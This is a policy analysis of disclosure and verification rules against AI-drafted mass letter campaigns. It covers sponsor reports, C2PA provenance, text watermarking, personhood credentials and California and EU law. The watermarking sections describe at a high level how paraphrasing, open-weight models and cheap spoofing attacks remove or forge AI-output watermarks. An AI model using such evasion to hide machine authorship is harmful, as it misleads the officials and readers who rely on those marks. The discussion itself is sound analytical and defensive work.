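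The question about AI use is the weakest item in the rule. The answer does not show an official whether the senders exist or agree with their letters. The best justification for the question is that software can reword a letter 20,000 times and hide that every version came from one source, but human copywriters can do the same. Asking whether the campaign supplied the text or varied its wording would be more useful and would treat AI and human writers alike. If the legislature insists on the AI question, it should specify that the rest of the rule survives if a court strikes that question down.

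The proof-of-consent requirement needs the most careful drafting. The Supreme Court has protected groups' membership lists since *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which Alabama had demanded the names of the civil rights group's members. The senders of letters have already given their names to the public body, but the consent records might also reveal who belongs to the tenants' union. The rule therefore lets officials inspect only a small sample and requires them to keep it confidential.

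A small sample can catch large-scale forgery. If 5 per cent of 20,000 letters are forged, a random sample of 100 has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one forgery. If only 1 per cent are forged, the chance is about 63 per cent. A sponsor could forge the consent records too, so officials should contact the people in the sample, and the state should punish false reports. Honest sponsors would have little extra work, because a platform that asks supporters to click before it sends anything can record the click.

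A challenger would probably argue that the rule collects information too broadly, like California's donor list. The state would answer that the rule covers only large paid campaigns on a pending decision, and only money given for those campaigns. Its defense would be stronger if officials used the reports, so the legislature should require staff to place each one beside the letters in the public file before a vote. The legislature should also exempt groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment, as courts already do for campaign reports.

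The funder, the count and the sampled consent records should survive, and the AI question might not.

### Could Washington override the states?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. In it, he created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment, and asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules.

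An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own. That takes an act of Congress or an agency using power that Congress has given it, and the FCC probably lacks such power over AI models. A national standard for AI models would also mostly concern developers, not campaigns that use their products. Rules requiring AI or bot labels are still more exposed to federal override than other disclosure rules, because Congress could easily describe them as state regulation of AI.

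The Federal Election Campaign Act overrides state law on congressional and presidential elections, and the Federal Election Commission interprets this to include states' rules on reporting campaign money. A state that extends its requirements for sponsor lines or AI labels to advertisements about candidates for Congress can expect objections under both the Act and the First Amendment.

The model report largely avoids both problems. It concerns letters to state and local bodies, and if the AI question were removed, it would apply equally to a campaign that hired typists.

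## Can provenance marks and identity checks show who is speaking?

Acme Energy could file a false sponsor report, so officials would like a way to check letters that doesn't depend on Acme's honesty. Two kinds of technology might help. Provenance data records where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or altered it. Proof of personhood shows that a message belongs to one real person, ideally without revealing who.

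Provenance data is of limited use here because an AI label shows only how a letter was written, not whether the person named at the bottom exists or agrees with it. Suppose 10,000 members of a tenants' union have a chatbot draft their letters, then read and send them, while a consultant types 400 letters by hand and signs them with stolen names. A perfect AI detector would flag all 10,000 genuine letters and pass all 400 forgeries.

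### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or AI image generator that follows the standard records what made the file, when, and what edits followed. It also computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check that the signature is valid and the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

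A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key signed this exact file, but not that the file's contents are true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one of the cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

Copying is a bigger problem, because a screenshot is a new file with no record attached, and many platforms discard the record when a user uploads the original. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Somebody who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can also leave out the signing step. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a file was made with AI.

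Letters are even less suited to signed metadata than pictures are. A tenant who pastes a chatbot's draft into an email copies only the words. A PDF can carry a signed record, but anyone can copy the text without the record. The method works better for speakers who want to be identified. For example, the tenants' union could sign its PDFs so that officials could tell them from imitations.

### How a detector scores a watermarked letter

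A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple version in 2023. Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret rule and the preceding token to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice a pattern because the sorting changes at every step, but anyone who knows the rule can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens.

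Ordinary writing should be about half green. In a passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, that means 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector finds 140, the passage is 40 above the expected number, and its score is 40 divided by 7.07, or 5.7. These invented examples show how the score changes:

| Passage | Tokens | Green tokens | Score | Unmarked passages that would score as high |
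|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI letter, as generated | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |
| The same letter, paraphrased | 200 | 112 | 1.7 | about 1 in 20 |
| Short AI comment | 40 | 28 | 2.5 | about 1 in 120 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about three unmarked passages in 100,000. It would probably flag none of 20,000 letters that people wrote themselves, but it would miss the paraphrased letter. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 would catch that letter but wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 20,000.

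Published tests show similar limits. In a second 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. With the false alarm rate set at one in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, while a 300-word letter has about 400. Google has used a related watermark called SynthID in its Gemini chatbot. It reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users noticed no loss of quality in a trial on nearly 20 million responses, but it acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens detection.

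An agency could recover some of the signal by scoring a campaign's letters together. If 100 paraphrased letters averaged 112 green tokens out of 200, the combined score would be about 17, far above any sensible threshold. The agency would have to count each repeated phrase only once, since the same phrase always produces the same green tokens. The result would be good evidence that AI wrote much of the campaign, but it wouldn't show whether any of the letters were forged.

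Watermarks can also mislead officials about genuine letters, because a tenant who writes her own letter and asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar may get back watermarked text. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker could spend under $50 to learn enough about a watermark to fake or remove it more than 80 per cent of the time. A sponsor can also avoid watermarks entirely by running an open-weight model with the watermarking switched off.

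Other detectors look for the general style of AI writing and don't need a watermark. They have improved a great deal. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that they wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in very short passages. But an agency that used it to discard letters would mostly discard those from people who had help with their writing. Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would also exclude 200 out of 20,000 people who had written every word themselves.

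### California's tools don't read letters

SB 1159 lets California agencies use verification tools that come from the state's AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024. The Act requires AI developers to put a hidden mark in images, audio and video and to offer a free tool that reads it. AB 853 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) delayed the Act's start from January to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders.

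Governor Newsom signed SB 1000, which rewrites much of the Act, on September 30, 2026, the same day he signed SB 1159. The text published by CalMatters (2026) shows that it took effect immediately. It changed the scope in several ways:

- The Act now covers developers of any size whose systems are publicly accessible in California. It previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users.
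- Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but the hidden mark must now state whether the system created or altered the content.
- Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until January 1, 2029.

SB 1000 did not change the later start dates, so the platforms' duties begin in early 2027 and the device makers' in early 2028. It also didn't extend the duties to text. The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but the duties apply only to other media, as TechInformed points out. An early draft of SB 942 covered text, according to LegiPlex. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analysis says that engineers have made progress on standards for watermarking images and video but that how to watermark text is "far less clear", which is probably why text was left out.

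The tools therefore still can't check an email, but they might help a clerk who receives a recorded voice message or video statement. Even then, each developer's tool only has to recognise content from that developer's own systems, though SB 1000 lets developers share a tool. If the clerk finds no mark, the recording could be real or come from a system the tool doesn't cover.

SB 1159 doesn't forbid agencies from using a commercial text detector, but since people are allowed to write with AI, a positive result wouldn't justify discarding a letter. Extending the Transparency Act to text would fill the gap between the two laws, but it wouldn't help an agency find forged letters.

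### Europe's rule for text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Whoever uses the AI has a separate duty to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give August 2, 2026 as the date the obligations start. The EU had already postponed part of the marking duty in June. Generative systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Cobalt, content already in circulation before August 2 needs no mark.

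The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code normally requires at least two layers of marking but accepts one for plain text, because plain text cannot carry metadata. Developers who sign must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, which would include a 300-word letter but not a two-sentence comment. Signatories also have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try every company's detector.

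The code also mentions logging, in which a developer keeps records of its system's output and checks suspicious text against them. PLMJ notes that logging suits text better than other media but isn't enough to comply on its own. Logging could catch lightly edited copies that a watermark detector misses. But it could also give the developer a file of people's political drafts, which is too great an intrusion on privacy just to find out whether a chatbot helped with a letter.

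The duty to label text does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Stephenson Harwood reports that the review must be substantive and that any material change by AI after approval cancels the exception. Acme can publish an AI-written article about gas heaters without a label if its editor checks the article carefully and Acme takes editorial responsibility for it. But if AI then rewrites the approved article for 1,000 accounts, Acme probably has to label the posts.

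The exception makes sense for a newspaper, because readers can hold the publisher responsible, but it doesn't help much with apparent support. The label would show readers that AI wrote Acme's posts, but it wouldn't have to name Acme. The marking rules wouldn't identify Acme either. PPC Land reports that under the guidelines, marks should record how content was made, not who made it.

The labelling duty mostly does not cover letters to officials. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's draft guidelines treated text as "published" only if an indefinite and fairly large number of people could read it, and private messages did not count. Under that test, 20,000 emails to a senator would not be covered. A comment in a public file might count, but its author could say she was trying to persuade an agency, not inform the public.

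The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the experts who led work on the code's marking rules as saying those rules were "aligned" with California's Act. That is broadly true of images, audio and video, but the two systems differ completely for letters. Americans may still get the European watermark, since a developer that builds one for Europe might leave it on everywhere.

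### Who can be made to carry the mark?

California's requirement that developers mark AI-generated content has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It applies whatever the content is about, and the mark contains factual details such as the system's name and the time of creation. Readers don't see the mark unless they look for it. A developer would argue that the state is compelling it to speak, and that courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws. The state would reply that a hidden mark is more like a serial number than a message.

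A mandatory text watermark would be harder to defend because it changes the words. If a retired teacher uses a chatbot to write to the mayor, the state would in effect be influencing the wording of a political letter. The changes are random and favour no opinion, so the burden is small, but the state would still have to explain what the watermark achieves. If it says the purpose is to help officials find invented supporters, a court could reasonably object that the watermark doesn't identify them.

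Civil liberties groups have other objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2024 that watermarks won't do much against disinformation, because people who want to deceive can remove them or use a system without them. The duty then falls mainly on honest users. Disability Rights California told the committee considering SB 1000 that labels could present the words of people who speak through an AI voice as synthetic and reveal that they have a disability. The exemption for assistive technology avoids this problem until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must indicate whether the system is mainly assistive technology, which could itself reveal a disability.

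Marks could also expose anonymous speakers. The mark on an AI-made picture must include a unique identifier and the time of creation. SB 1000 restricts what the verification tools may reveal and what developers may do with personal information from them, but it doesn't appear to stop a developer from keeping ordinary account records. If those records include the identifier, an official with a subpoena might be able to trace the picture on an anonymous leaflet to the person who made it. A mark that identified only the AI system would avoid this risk.

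The duties on platforms are more vulnerable to legal challenge. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in content. A platform could argue that the state is making it add labels to other people's posts. Judge Mendez thought such labeling was similar to editing when he blocked AB 2655. California has a better argument this time, because the platform only has to pass on information already in the file and doesn't have to decide whether a post is deceptive.

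AB 853 also bars sites that host AI models from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. Those sites could cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The ruling doesn't make every rule about software unconstitutional, but a state that limits who may share a model will have to justify the limit. The practical benefit is also doubtful, since people can download the same model from a site outside the state.

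Duties on speakers carry the greatest constitutional risk. A law against removing a text watermark would be especially strange because people remove watermarks by rewriting the text, so the teacher could break the law by improving her own letter.

### Proving that somebody is a person

Proof of personhood is closer to what officials need because it concerns the sender and ignores the wording. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a version in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). Applied to public comments, it would work roughly like this:

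1. An issuer, such as a state licensing office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have its credential.
2. The issuer puts a cryptographic credential on her phone.
3. When she comments on a proposal, her phone proves to the agency that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for her on that proposal but different everywhere else. The agency can spot a second comment from her, but it can't link her to comments on other subjects.

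Paraphrasing and open-weight models don't defeat this method, because it doesn't examine the text. If the phone has to answer a fresh challenge each time, nobody can copy the proof and reuse it. The proof shows that somebody used a credential the issuer gave to one person, but not that that person read the letter, agrees with it or lives in the district.

She could also lend or sell her credential. Paying 20,000 people $5 each to use theirs would cost Acme $100,000, while generating 20,000 letters with AI might cost $1,760. The check would make false support much more expensive but would not prevent it. Accepting credentials from several issuers would also weaken the check, because somebody with credentials from five of them could comment five times. Nobody seems to have measured how often such a system would fail in a real public consultation. The failure rate would depend heavily on how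 carefully issuers check applicants and how many people sell their credentials.

The check would also exclude some real people. The University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million voting-age US citizens had no current driver's licence. Some people have no smartphone, and others wouldn't trust the issuer. An issuer could use biometrics instead of documents, as the company World does by scanning irises, but that creates other risks. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected people's biometric data unlawfully and ordered the company to delete it.

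The people most likely to be put off by identity checks include those with good reasons for anonymity. For example, a gas company's employee might want to tell regulators that its heaters are unsafe. Even if the cryptography hides her name from the agency, she has to trust that the issuer built it properly and that nobody can match the time she used her phone with the time the comment arrived. The mathematics may well be sound, but she can't easily check this, and she could lose her job if her trust is misplaced.

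A legal requirement to prove personhood before posting about politics would probably fail in court. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to promote a cause door to door. The permits were free, and the village said it wanted to prevent fraud. The Court still objected that people had to give up their anonymity and notify the government before talking to their neighbours. A state might cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which let Texas require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. But that case concerned material that the state may keep from children, whereas people of any age may discuss politics.

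An agency has more freedom to ask for a credential with the comments it receives, because it doesn't have to listen to everyone. It should still make the credential optional. It could report, for example, that 6,000 commenters had proved they were different people and 14,000 had not, and read the arguments from both groups. Many laws also give companies and associations a right to comment, and they can't hold a credential meant for one human being.

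### Asking the people named

The simplest alternative is to email each named sender and ask whether they sent the letter. This check works no matter how the letter was written, and an agency could do it now. It is most useful against stolen names, if the letter gives the victim's real address. The agency should send the message as soon as the letter arrives, when a genuine sender is expecting it. South Coast's staff wrote to 172 people about the gas heater emails and got only five replies.

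A click on the confirmation link proves that somebody controls the mailbox, but not that the person named on the letter exists. A sponsor can create mailboxes for its invented supporters and have software click every link. Suppose 20,000 letters arrive:

- 12,000 come from real supporters, of whom 60 per cent confirm. That gives 7,200 confirmations.
- 5,000 use stolen names with the victims' real email addresses. None of the victims confirm.
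- 3,000 come from invented people whose mailboxes the sponsor controls. All 3,000 confirm.

The agency now has 10,200 confirmed letters and has removed all the stolen names. But invented people have risen from 15 to 29 per cent of the total, because the sponsor's software confirms every letter it sends in their names, while some real people forget to confirm theirs. An agency that treated a confirmed letter as proof of a real supporter would be worse off in that respect than before.

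The agency could correct this by posting letters to a random sample of the confirmed senders who gave a home address. Out of 100 letters, about 29 would go to people who don't exist. Some would come back as undeliverable, and staff could phone or visit the senders who didn't answer. A sponsor that can create 3,000 email accounts in an afternoon can't easily set up 3,000 home addresses. The agency could still read the arguments of people who gave no home address, and it would report their submissions separately.

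Email confirmation is less intrusive than a personhood check because most people only have to click a link, and nobody needs a smartphone credential or an iris scan. But a confirmation message could expose a whistleblower who shares an email account, so she should be able to decline and still have her submission kept in the file. People who rarely read email will confirm less often than people who work at a desk, so the confirmed total will still be an imperfect measure of support.

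Voluntary labels are cheaper still, and a sponsor who wants officials to trust its letters has some reason to use them. An official learns much more from "Drafted by the tenants' union with AI, and approved by the sender" than from "AI-generated", because the longer label names the organiser and includes a claim about consent that somebody can check. A forger can add the same words, or leave them off and hope the letter looks more genuine without them. Senator Josh Becker, SB 1000's author, gave a similar warning about pictures: visible labels can imply that anything unlabelled is authentic. An agency that invites such labels should therefore include labelled and unlabelled letters in the same random check.
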